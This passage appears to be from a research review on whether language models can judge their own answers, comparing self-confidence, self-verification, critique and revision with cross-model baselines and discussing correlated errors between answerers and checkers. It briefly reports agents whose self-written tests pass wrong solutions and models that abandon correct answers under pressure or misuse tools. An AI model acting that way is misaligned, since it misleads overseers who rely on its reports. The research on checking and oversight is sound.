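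Moran and Whiting say that one would expect no signal when both models are computing, which is puzzling. If a trial solution shows a model whether it can solve a problem, pairs of reasoning models should also show a correlation whenever one finds the solution and the other doesn't. The signal may be missing instead because two reasoning models seldom differed on these problems, which would leave little to correlate.

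### A model's own confidence against the average

In another comparison, Moran and Whiting picked models with typical accuracy and confidence for each benchmark and asked each one the same yes/no question 20 times. They used the share of yeses as the model's own confidence, and compared it with the average judgement of all the models and with a simple regression on the question's text, using features such as length and readability. The table gives the AUROC of each for predicting whether the model was right.

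| Benchmark and model | Own confidence | Average of all models | Question text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| MathBench, GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| SciCode, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| OmniMath, Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| SQuAD, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| SQuAD, GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

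The average did better in six of the seven cases and nearly tied in the other. In three cases, crude features of the question did at least as well as the model's confidence. When Moran and Whiting added similar features of the model's explanation, such as hedging words, the regression reached 0.79 on LegalBench and 0.71 on MMLU-Pro. The explanations therefore contained information about correctness that the yes or no did not.

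A model's own confidence may still add information. An average over many models cancels errors that are peculiar to each one, while 20 samples from one model all share that model's errors. The average could therefore outperform the samples even if every model had some private information about its own errors.

The yes-or-no format also limits the result, because it can't show that a model is slightly less sure of one question than of another. The models gave their judgements before answering or, in a second version, after Moran and Whiting told them they had answered correctly with help, so they never rated an answer that might be wrong. Shared difficulty should matter most for judgements made before an attempt. A model could still have private information about an answer it has just given.

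### Learning from other models' records

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested judgements of finished answers. They trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether answers to multiple-choice questions from MMLU were right, training each model once on its own graded answers and once on the other model's. When the predictors could see the answer, Qwen was better than Llama at predicting both its own correctness and Llama's. Xiao and colleagues attributed this to Qwen knowing more of the answers. Qwen got 83.5% of the questions right, and Llama got 78.3%.

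To remove that advantage, they hid the answers. Llama then predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. Xiao and colleagues take the tie as evidence against self-knowledge, but the evidence is weak because Llama was right about 78% of the time, so a predictor that always predicted success would have scored about the same. If neither model learned much about which questions Llama would fail, the comparison can't show which had better access to that information.

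Their other experiment is more convincing. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the graded answers of eight models and called the result a generalized correctness model. They compared it with copies of Qwen3-8B that each learned from one model's answers. For predicting Qwen3-8B's own correctness, the copy trained on Qwen3-8B's answers had an AUROC of 0.835 and the generalized model had 0.867. Across all eight models, the generalized model was ahead by 0.041 on average. It was also ahead on Phi-3-mini, which was not among the eight, with 0.876 against 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own answers.

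Most of this skill seems to come from knowledge of the subject rather than of the target. In a version where the predictor saw only the question and the chosen option, leaving out the target's name lowered the AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847. The generalized model's prediction is therefore mainly another model's estimate of whether the answer is right, improved by training. It was also trained on eight times as many graded answers as each single-model predictor. So an outsider can outperform self-assessment, but this comparison doesn't test whether adding the target's own confidence would improve the outsider's prediction.

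### How agreement hides private information

Comparisons on ordinary test sets can miss self-knowledge because models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions. In Ashuach and colleagues' tests of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. Where both succeed or both fail, any signal in the outsider's internal states that predicts its own success also predicts the target model's.

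They therefore looked separately at questions that one model got right and the other wrong. Among these, the advantage on factual questions was small. After they added a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, the target's states had a higher AUROC in 11 of 12 factual comparisons, by 0.015 to 0.034.

Even this result overstates what a user would gain. On these questions the target is right exactly when the outsider is wrong, so any information in the outsider's states about its own success is misleading about the target's. A user also can't pick out these questions in advance. The result still implies that a model's internal states hold some information specific to that model.

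### Models that predict their own behaviour

The best-known evidence for self-knowledge concerns models' behaviour rather than the correctness of their answers. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict, without reasoning first, properties of answers they had not yet given, such as the second character or whether they would choose an even number. The researchers trained each model on about 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, trained other models on the same examples, and tested them all on new kinds of prompts.

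Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. Because each model predicted itself better than the other model did, the advantage can't come from one model being better at the task. More data did not help the outsider much, as GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

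In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no new questions about GPT-4o itself. Afterwards, the model's predictions of its own behaviour matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

The advantage has limits. Models could not predict properties of long outputs, such as the main character of a story they would write. Llama predicted with 74.5% accuracy whether it would give in to a user's doubts about its answer, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior slightly better, at 76.5%.

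Later work has questioned how general the effect is. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an objection that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and that each model is most similar to itself. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour and each other's, and found no advantage for self-prediction. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, found that a model's explanations of its answers were better guides to its behaviour than explanations by a different model that had given the same answers.

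Models seem weak at predicting their own broader tendencies. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models to predict how often they would do things like abandon a correct answer under pressure or misuse a tool. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions had an average correlation of only 0.24 with their behaviour. Their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" had a correlation of 0.28, and the average of other models' predictions about themselves had a correlation of 0.35.

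### The delegation and second-chance games

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, studies models' decisions instead of their confidence reports. The Delegate Game shows a model how a teammate did on 50 questions. For each new question, the model either answers or passes the question to the teammate, with the goal of maximizing the team's score. If a model can distinguish the questions it can answer from those it can't, it should answer the ones it got right in an earlier test and pass the others to the teammate.

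A model could also do this by passing on questions that look hard. Ackerman therefore computed the partial correlation between earlier correctness and the decision to answer, which is the correlation left after removing the effects of other variables from both. These variables included the question's topic, length, share of non-alphabetic characters and, for some questions, human difficulty ratings. For models whose token probabilities were available, they also included the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would get the question right.

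Many of the partial correlations were significant, but the highest across 17 models and four question sets was 0.3. Ackerman also replaced correctness with the entropy of the model's token probabilities over the answer options in the earlier test, and this partial correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model.

The models gained little from this ability. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its team's accuracy above what the better partner would have scored alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one question set and 8.6 on another. Models also followed misleading cues. Several were more likely to pass on factual questions with numerical answers, although they had done better than average on those.

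In the Second Chance Game, the model sees a question it has already answered, with the answer removed. It is told that the answer was wrong and has to choose a different one. To do this reliably, it has to predict what it would have said. Since any new wording changes some answers, Ackerman compared the results with a neutral version in which the model is told that its response was lost in transmission. Many models changed their answers more often when told they were wrong, but the increase was at most half of what perfect self-prediction would produce.

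A model could also change more answers by guessing, by choosing implausible options or by becoming more erratic. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had results on both question sets that none of these strategies could explain. For example, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the game, found that when GPT-4o changed its answer to a factual question, it moved to the option it had originally ranked second 73% of the time. A random choice among the other three options would give 33%.

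### Do these results conflict?

Binder and colleagues' experiments and the Second Chance Game test whether a model can predict what it will say. Asked when the Suez Canal opened, a model might correctly predict that it will answer "1859" without knowing that the right answer is 1869. Its behaviour depends on its weights and the prompt, but correctness also depends on a fact outside the model, as Binder and colleagues point out. Success at self-prediction is therefore compatible with Moran and Whiting's results.

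The Delegate Game is harder to reconcile with them, because it does concern correctness. But Ackerman's baseline is weaker. It covers how hard a question looks to people, while Moran and Whiting compare each model with other language models. Some questions may be hard for many models for reasons that the listed features miss, and this shared difficulty could produce a partial correlation of 0.3. In a 2026 presentation of the study, Ackerman accepts that the game can't fully eliminate such confounds. The correlation with entropy is better evidence that models use their own uncertainty, but another model's entropy on the same questions might predict the decisions just as well.

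There may also be little self-knowledge to find. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the reliable variation in each behaviour is specific to one model. For the ability to answer questions in different subjects, the share was only about 4%, because largely the same subjects are hard for different models. There is more room for self-knowledge on individual questions, where Ashuach and colleagues found that models disagree in a fifth to a quarter of cases.

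One experiment could separate these explanations. Several models of similar accuracy would answer the same questions, and each would rate its own answers and everyone else's. For model A and question i, the regression would be:

log-odds(A is right on i) = α + β₁D_i + β₂O_i + β₃C_i

Here D is the share of other models that got the question right, O is the other models' average confidence in A's answer, and C is A's own confidence in it. If β₃ is positive on held-out questions, A's confidence adds information beyond D and O.

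However, β₃ could be positive just because D and O are noisy, like the noisy baselines described earlier. To check this, the researcher would replace C with one outsider's confidence in A's answer and remove that outsider from the average. If that outsider adds as much as A did, A has no special access. Some outsiders should be models closely related to A, to test whether any advantage only reflects similarity. The models should also rate each question before answering, without solving it first, and predict both which answer they will give and whether it will be right.

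If the pattern Ashuach and colleagues found in internal states also holds for reports, A's own confidence should add a little on factual questions and nothing in mathematics. If Moran and Whiting's result extends to finished answers, it should add nothing in either area, even for models that can predict what they will say.

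## Does asking a model to check or criticise its answer add information?

Checking an answer takes more work than reporting confidence in it. The model reads the question and a finished answer and looks for a mistake. It can then give a verdict or score, write a critique that names a fault, or revise the answer.

Scores, critiques and revisions need different tests. Researchers can add a score directly to a regression with the baseline. A critique has to be read, so they compare a judge who sees the critique with one who sees only the answer. For revisions, most studies report the change in accuracy, which depends on whether the model detected its wrong answers and whether it could fix them.

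### The probability of "True"

The most common self-verification score is P(True), the true-or-false rating that Kadavath and colleagues used as a confidence. After showing the model the question and its answer, the researcher reads off the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next token:

P(True) = p("True") / [p("True") + p("False")]

If "True" has a probability of 0.6 and "False" 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) adds up the probabilities of each word's variants, such as "TRUE", before calculating the score.

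Phalod tested five small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on science questions from ARC-Challenge and on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The baselines use the log-probability of each option's text, either averaged over its tokens or summed. These are some of the AUROCs:

| Test and model | Averaged log-probability | Summed log-probability | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
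| ARC-Challenge, Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 |
| ARC-Challenge, Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.759 |
| ARC-Challenge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen-7B | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| TruthfulQA, Phi-2 | 0.590 | 0.659 | 0.608 |
| TruthfulQA, TinyLlama | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |

For Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, P(True) did so much better than the averaged log-probability that it must contain information the average lacks, though the average was barely better than chance. The summed log-probability, which needs no second run of the model, beat P(True) for all five models on TruthfulQA. Phalod compared the signals without combining them, so P(True) might still add information even where it scored lower.

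TinyLlama's P(True) on TruthfulQA is another reversed scale. Turned around, it would have an AUROC of 0.637, higher than either baseline.

The two baselines also choose different answers, which makes their error rates harder to compare. Suppose a system withholds the fifth of Qwen-7B's ARC-Challenge answers with the lowest confidence. Of the remaining answers, 27.1% are wrong with P(True) and 23.5% with the summed log-probability. But with P(True), 39.8% of the answers were wrong before any were withheld. Even a perfect signal, withholding 20 wrong answers from every 100, would have left 19.8 wrong among the other 80, or 24.8%. The error rate with the summed log-probability is below this limit because its answers were more accurate to begin with, so the lower rate does not show that it is the better confidence signal.

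Larger models are not clearly better at judging their own answers. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) tested five reasoning models on hard mathematics and science problems. For GPT-OSS-120B, the largest, P(True) had AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.57, while a measure based on the token probabilities of its reasoning had 0.57 to 0.73. P(True) worked best for a Nemotron model with 9 billion parameters, at 0.62 to 0.72.

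These figures are lower than Phalod's best partly because the test is stricter. Iwase and colleagues compared right and wrong attempts at the same question, then averaged over questions. Phalod pooled the questions, so P(True) could score well just by tracking question difficulty. The stricter figure matters for choosing among several attempts at one question, but the pooled figure can be used to decide which questions to send to an expert, as long as the baseline includes difficulty.

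How the researcher asks for the check also matters. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) had models choose the best of their own solutions to coding and mathematics problems. Models that scored each solution separately from 1 to 10 often overrated plausible but wrong ones. Comparing solutions in pairs improved the accuracy of the chosen solution by up to 10%. But a pairwise check also gives the model a second solution, and disagreement between the two is a sign of error. Some of the gain may therefore come from information that the researcher could have got by measuring how often the model's solutions agree.

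### When a verdict should overturn a vote

A verdict can add information and still be too weak to act on. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), models with 4 to 12 billion parameters answered each mathematics problem four times. When the answers differed, a checker marked each one as sound or flawed without seeing how many votes that answer had. A fixed rule then chose among the answers marked sound, or kept the majority answer if there were none.

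On one set of school mathematics problems, answers with one, two or three of the four votes were right 9.7%, 51.1% and 77.8% of the time. As odds, these are about 0.11, 1.05 and 3.5. To prefer an answer with one vote to an answer with three, the checker's evidence has to outweigh a ratio of about 32. The strength of that evidence is its likelihood ratio:

Λ = P(answer passes | right) / P(answer passes | wrong)

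When the models checked their own answers, Λ was 1.6 on school problems (GSM8K) and 1.3 on harder ones (MATH-500). When a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, checked them, Λ was 47.5 on GSM8K and 11.8 on MATH-500. With the same prompt and rule, self-checking lowered accuracy by 3.3 and 2.3 percentage points compared with the majority vote, while checking by gpt-oss-120b raised it by 5.0 and 5.9.

The self-check was weak, but a Λ of 1.6 means it still gave some information. It would be enough to break a 2–2 tie, and a regression that also included the votes could give it a suitably small weight. Accuracy fell because the rule let a weak verdict override strong evidence from the votes. Even 1.6 may overstate what the verdict adds, because it pools answers with different numbers of votes, and answers with more votes may simply look sounder.

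The stronger checker, gpt-oss-120b, may have done well because it could solve the problems itself. Agrawal and colleagues did not test how often it got the original problems right on its own. If it nearly always gets them right, a user would do better to ask it for the answer.

### What a written critique adds for a judge

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI compared three abilities in models that summarized texts: writing good summaries, telling good summaries from flawed ones, and writing critiques that point out flaws. Their results suggested that even large models had knowledge about flaws that did not appear in their critiques. A model's score for an answer can therefore contain information that its written critique lacks. The critiques still helped human evaluators, who found about 50% more flaws when they saw them, according to *FindTheFlaws* (2025).

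Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, measured how critiques affect a model judge. A stronger model answered coding problems or abstract puzzles and defended its answer. The same model, acting as a critic, agreed or disagreed and gave its reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers.

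Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. Where the critic helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers and rejected right ones about as often as before. A second independent defence of the answer did not have the same effect on the coding problems, so the gain there did not come just from more text or computation.

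These gains are measured against a judge who has read only the answerer's defence, and such defences make judges more willing to accept wrong answers. A judge who sees only the answer is a better baseline for whether a critique adds information. In the three successful pairings, the critic's own verdicts were more accurate than this baseline judge's, and judges who read the critique scored within 3 points of the critic. The critique therefore raised their accuracy by roughly the difference between the critic and the baseline judge. In the other two pairings, the critic was barely more accurate than the baseline judge.

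But the judges may have benefited only from the critic's verdict. If a judge who reads the full critique is no more accurate than the critic's "agree" or "disagree", the reasons may add nothing to the verdict. Researchers could test this by giving a third group of judges the verdict without the text. Elasky and colleagues did find that the successful judges worked through the problem themselves in 91% to 100% of the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed. The gpt-oss-20b judge did so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one, because it mostly summarized the critique.

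The critic's verdicts were informative even though the same model had produced the answers. The models solved 60% to 74% of the problems, so a verifier that accepted every answer would have been right equally often. Their verdicts were right 76% to 91% of the time.

### Invented faults

Critics also report faults that don't exist. In *Counsel* (2026), human reviewers checked critiques of AI agents' work. GPT-OSS-120B's critiques had a precision of 60% on data-analysis coding and 58% on customer-service tasks. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025) examined over 100 critiques and the responses they led to. It found that unhelpful critics often focused on style or surface details and missed serious errors.

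Elasky and colleagues' critics mostly made the opposite error of endorsing wrong answers. *ProofCouncil* (2026), which describes an AI agent that works on open mathematical problems, reports both kinds of error. The agent's critic rejected one solution at every stage, although human referees considered it correct up to minor revisions, and accepted another that relied on an unproved claim. On a third problem, a critic that had followed the earlier drafts accepted incomplete solutions seven times, while a fresh critic rejected all of them.

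A bad critique does more harm when a model uses it to revise an answer. In *CompassJudger-2* (2025), several models revised their answers using critiques from two critics. The better critic's critiques raised every model's scores, while the weaker critic's often lowered them. A critic also needs to know the constraints an answer must meet. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a system that had to follow a user's instructions revised its answers using feedback from a judge that could not see the constraints. The revised answers were worse than the originals, and the loss grew with each round.

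### Keeping right answers and repairing wrong ones

Revision changes accuracy in two ways. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, separate them with a simple formula:

accuracy after = accuracy before × keep rate + (1 − accuracy before) × repair rate

The keep rate is the share of right answers that stay right after revision, and the repair rate is the share of wrong answers that become right.

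Suppose a model gets 640 of 1,000 questions right and then reviews its answers. It keeps 90% of the right ones, so it loses 64. It also repairs 64 of the 360 wrong ones, a repair rate of 17.8%. The two effects cancel:

0.64 × 0.90 + 0.36 × 0.178 = 0.64

The review may still have produced useful information. Suppose the model also replaced 116 wrong answers with other wrong answers. It then changed 244 answers, of which 64 (26%) were originally right. Of the 756 it left alone, 576 (76%) were right. A user who withheld every changed answer would get 76% accuracy on the rest, compared with 64% across all answers, even though the revisions did not raise overall accuracy.

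Accuracy can also rise when the model hasn't detected any errors. If it ignored its first answers, solved every problem again more carefully and got 70% right regardless of the first result, the keep and repair rates would both be 70%, and accuracy would rise to 70%. Whether it changed an answer might be very weak evidence of whether the first one was wrong.

Revision is more likely to lower a model's accuracy when most of its answers are already right. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on GSM8K, Llama3-8B kept 91.7% of its right answers and corrected 44.9% of its wrong ones, which raised its accuracy from 71.0% to 78.1%. GPT-4 Turbo kept 96.8% of its right answers, but its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1% because it had few wrong answers to correct.

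Yang and colleagues also changed how they asked Llama3-8B to review its answers to BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. The last column gives the accuracies calculated from the formula, using a starting accuracy of 62.3%.

| Request | Keep rate | Repair rate | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the question again | 86.0% | 29.8% | 64.8% |
| Encourage confidence | 96.1% | 8.9% | 63.2% |
| Encourage criticism | 54.6% | 62.3% | 57.5% |

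On a yes/no question, changing an answer amounts to judging it wrong. When asked to be critical, the model changed 62.3% of its wrong answers and 45.4% of its right ones. When simply asked again, it changed 29.8% of the wrong answers and 14.0% of the right ones. Both sets of changes have an AUROC of 0.58 for telling wrong answers from right ones. Accuracy after revision differs by 7 points between the two requests, mainly because the model changed its answers far more often when asked to be critical. Accuracy after revision therefore can't be used to tell which request gives the more informative check.

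### An uninformative gain and an informative failure

In Tanveer's (2026) *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 52 of 100 olympiad problems. Three reviewers then accepted or rejected each solution with a written critique, and Gemini revised the rejected ones. Tanveer recorded what happened after every rejection.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | AUROC of verdict | Accuracy after revision |
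|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini itself | 41 of 48 | 18 of 52 | 0.75 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 of 48 | 1 of 52 | 0.77 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 48 | 0 of 52 | 0.52 | 52% |

Gemini's verdicts on its own answers were informative, although the gain from self-review was not statistically significant and Tanveer criticizes it for rejecting 35% of Gemini's right answers. The answers Gemini accepted were right 83% of the time, and those it rejected were right 31% of the time. Knowing the verdict removes about 0.21 of the 1.00 bits of uncertainty about whether an answer is right, compared with 0.31 bits for gpt-oss-20b. But the baseline does not include a measure of difficulty, so it is unclear how much of this information only reflects which problems look hard.

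Gemini corrected only 9 of the 41 wrong answers it had rejected. It also rejected 18 right answers, but its mistaken critiques did limited harm because it changed only 3 of those answers, all to wrong ones. If it had changed all 18 to wrong answers, accuracy would have ended at 43%.

The results come from one answering model and 100 problems, and Tanveer had to shorten the solutions that reviewers saw to their last 2,000 characters. But the problems had numerical answers that a program could grade exactly, so the grading didn't depend on a judge model. *RAudit* (2026) scored the same revisions with two judge models, and whether critique appeared to help depended on the judge.

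### Self-correction since 2023

Early studies reported large gains from self-correction. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues pointed out that some of these studies had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. Without the correct answers or other outside feedback, the models they tested did not improve their reasoning and often got worse.

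Newer models still struggle to correct their answers. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) asked models to review and revise their answers without extended reasoning. When GPT-4.1 or gpt-oss-120b changed an answer to a hard mathematics problem, the new answer was wrong about two thirds of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed only 27 answers to graduate-level science questions, and 78% of the new answers were wrong.

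These figures are less bad than they sound, because replacing one wrong answer with another does not lower accuracy. Nilayam and colleagues also report that fewer than 2% of changes affected right answers. If that held for GPT-4.1, about a third of its changes corrected a wrong answer and almost none made a right answer wrong, so accuracy should have risen. But the 2% figure is hard to reconcile with the 9-point fall they report in Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy in debates among several models, because a fall that large requires many right answers to become wrong or unreadable.

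Some experiments make self-correction look better by planting errors for the model to find. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) inserted arithmetic mistakes into models' reasoning on GSM8K. In 55% to 78% of cases, DeepSeek-R1 models gave the right final answer even though their reasoning still led to a wrong one.

The models rarely recovered from their own mistakes. Phan and colleagues put the rate at 1.9% or less, but that is a share of all questions, most of which the models reasoned through correctly. When their natural reasoning ended in a wrong answer, the models recovered in 0% to 11% of cases. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) similarly found that non-reasoning models caught 4% to 11% of their own natural errors when a user presented the errors to them.

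### When checking is easier than solving

A check is most likely to add information when it takes less work than solving the problem. Factoring 8,051 into two primes requires a search, but if a model proposes 83 × 91, a single multiplication gives 7,553 and shows that the answer is wrong. The date the Suez Canal opened has no similarly easy check. Without a source, the model can only recall the date again or compare it with other facts it remembers.

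People also find checking easier on some tasks. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people answered mathematics questions from the Chinese university entrance exam correctly 66% of the time, but reached the right conclusion 83% of the time when critiquing others' answers. Part of this advantage came from the work others had already put into those answers. When the researchers used majority votes to compare the two tasks at similar total effort, the gap shrank to 82% for answering and 87% for critiquing.

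Checking an answer is not always reliable, even when it is easier than producing one. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on valid proofs and on flawed ones. Scores ranged from 77% for Qwen3.5-35B to 88% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models accepted more flawed proofs, and an unsuitable prompt lowered GPT-5.2's score by 27%.

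A critique can give its reader something easy to check. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) requires every critique to include a "witness", such as a counterexample or a failing test, that a verifier can check within a fixed budget, so the reader doesn't have to trust the critic. In the terms introduced earlier, a good witness adds usable information for a reader who could not have found the fault but can confirm it.

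### What tools and tests change

A tool can add information that the model could not get by rereading its answer. If a program crashes when the model runs it, the error message comes from outside the model's weights. A database can supply a fact that the model never learned.

*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) shows how flagging a likely error differs from supplying the correct value. Its first check compared models' claims with a database and gave the models the correct value when it found an error. For one property of materials, this caught only 19% of errors. The researchers added a second check that flagged answers when repeated samples disagreed, and detection rose to about 95%. But accuracy did not improve, because the second check supplied no correct value. Models often replaced one wrong number with another, and only 46% of the regenerated answers were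 right.

Programming agents can run tests as they work. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared what ten command-line agents concluded from their own checks with the results of the official tests. To get those results, they rebuilt the computer's state from when each agent first had a complete solution and ran the official tests on it.

The agents' checks caught 61% of wrong solutions and passed 90% of right ones. The solutions they flagged were wrong 93% of the time, but the ones they passed were right only 52% of the time. The averages imply that only about 31% of first solutions were right, so a pass still raised the chance that a solution was right by about 20 percentage points.

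The agents then repaired 49% of the errors they detected, and their success rate rose by an average of 25 percentage points from first solution to final result. In Tanveer's experiment, Gemini had only its own critique to work from and repaired 22% of the errors it detected. The tasks and models differ, but an agent that can see which command failed and try again has a clear advantage.

Agents can also improve a solution by continuing to work on it, so not all of this gain shows that the checks were informative. An agent that misunderstands a task may also write a test that its wrong solution passes. A test that someone else wrote, or that comes with the task, is therefore stronger evidence than one the agent wrote.

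## Do the checker's errors coincide with the answerer's?

Any second judgement, such as the tests that agents write for themselves, can repeat the mistake it should catch. A checker can be right about 90% of answers and still be useless if the 10% it misjudges are the incorrect ones. Its value depends on both how often it errs and how often its errors coincide with the answerer's.

### Combining two forecasts

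Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, traces the best way of combining two numerical forecasts to Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*. Suppose both forecasts are unbiased, their errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and the errors correlate at ρ. A combination that gives forecast 2 a weight of w and forecast 1 the rest has this error variance:

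(1 − w)²σ₁² + w²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight:

w = (σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

The denominator is the variance of the difference between the two errors, so it is positive unless the forecasts are identical. The weight is therefore positive only if ρ is below σ₁/σ₂. A forecast more accurate than the existing one always meets this condition, but a less accurate one meets it only if the correlation between their errors is low enough. With the table's values of σ₁ = 1 and σ₂ = 1.25, the limit is 0.8.

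| Error correlation ρ | Best weight on forecast 2 | Variance with best weight | Variance with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.14 |
| 0.9 | −0.40 | 0.95 | 1.20 |

When the correlation between the two forecasts' errors is 0.8, forecast 2 is equivalent to forecast 1 plus unrelated noise, so it is redundant. Above 0.8 it becomes useful again, but with a negative weight, like the out-of-date forecasts that Fair and Shiller describe.

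Elliott notes that a simple average often does better in practice, and that the usual explanation is error in estimating the best weights. But at a correlation of 0.8, a simple average is worse than forecast 1 alone.

Different language models' numerical errors can correlate strongly. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared 15 models' rough numerical estimates. Two models' average errors on the same question correlated at 0.64 to 0.67, on measures that limit the influence of extreme values. If 15 equally accurate models all correlated at 0.65, averaging them would remove about a third of the error variance, compared with 93% if their errors were independent. Taking more samples from one model would not reduce this shared error, because it only averages out random variation around that model's typical error.

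### Why raw agreement misleads

For right/wrong judgements, what matters is how often both judges are wrong together. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and their errors correlate at ρ:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, split the rate at which two models both misjudge a claim into two parts. The first is p₁p₂, the product of the models' error rates, which is the overlap expected by chance. The rest comes from correlated errors. With error rates of 10% and 5%, both models are wrong on 0.5% of claims if their errors are independent, and on up to 5% if they are not.

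Suppose an answerer and a checker each get 900 of 1,000 yes/no questions right.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 850 |
| Only one right | 180 | 100 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 50 |
| Agreement | 82% | 90% |
| Answerer's errors that the checker exposes | 90% | 50% |
| Odds ratio | 1 | 17 |

The agreement rate changes by only 8 points, while the share of exposed errors falls by 40. The odds ratio shows the difference much more clearly. It is the number of questions both models got right times the number both got wrong, divided by the number only the first got right times the number only the second got right. A value of 1 means the two models' errors are unrelated.

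Accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, as Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out. They start from a measure called error consistency, which removes the agreement expected from the two accuracies a₁ and a₂:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

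For the two models in the table, expected agreement is 82%, so k is 0 with independent errors and 0.44 with shared ones. Two models that were each 60% accurate and also agreed on 82% of questions would have a k of 0.63.

Questions with more than two possible answers need a further correction. If one model says the Suez Canal opened in 1859 and another says 1854, both are wrong, but a user who sees both answers can tell that at least one is wrong. Error consistency counts this as agreement. CAPA, the measure that Goel and colleagues propose, counts it as disagreement and also uses the probabilities that the models gave to each option.

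A checker's verdict is redundant when it accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate. Suppose a checker copies the answerer's yes or no but flips one in eight at random. If the answerer is right 90% of the time, this checker is right 80% of the time. But it agrees with 87.5% of both right and wrong answers, so its agreement doesn't help tell them apart. An independent checker with the same accuracy would agree with 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones.

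### Models that accept their own mistakes

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured shared errors with an audit called VeriMap. They tested six small vision-language models, which answer text questions about images, on five sets of questions about medical images. They then gave each model the image, the question and its own answer in a fresh conversation and had it judge whether the answer was correct.

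On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers, with rates from 46% for Phi-4-Multimodal to 92% for HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B. Balanced accuracy averaged about 55%, which implies that they accepted about 81% of their right answers. An acceptance therefore multiplied the odds that an answer was right by only 1.15, even less than the 1.6 that Agrawal and colleagues found when small text models checked their own school mathematics.

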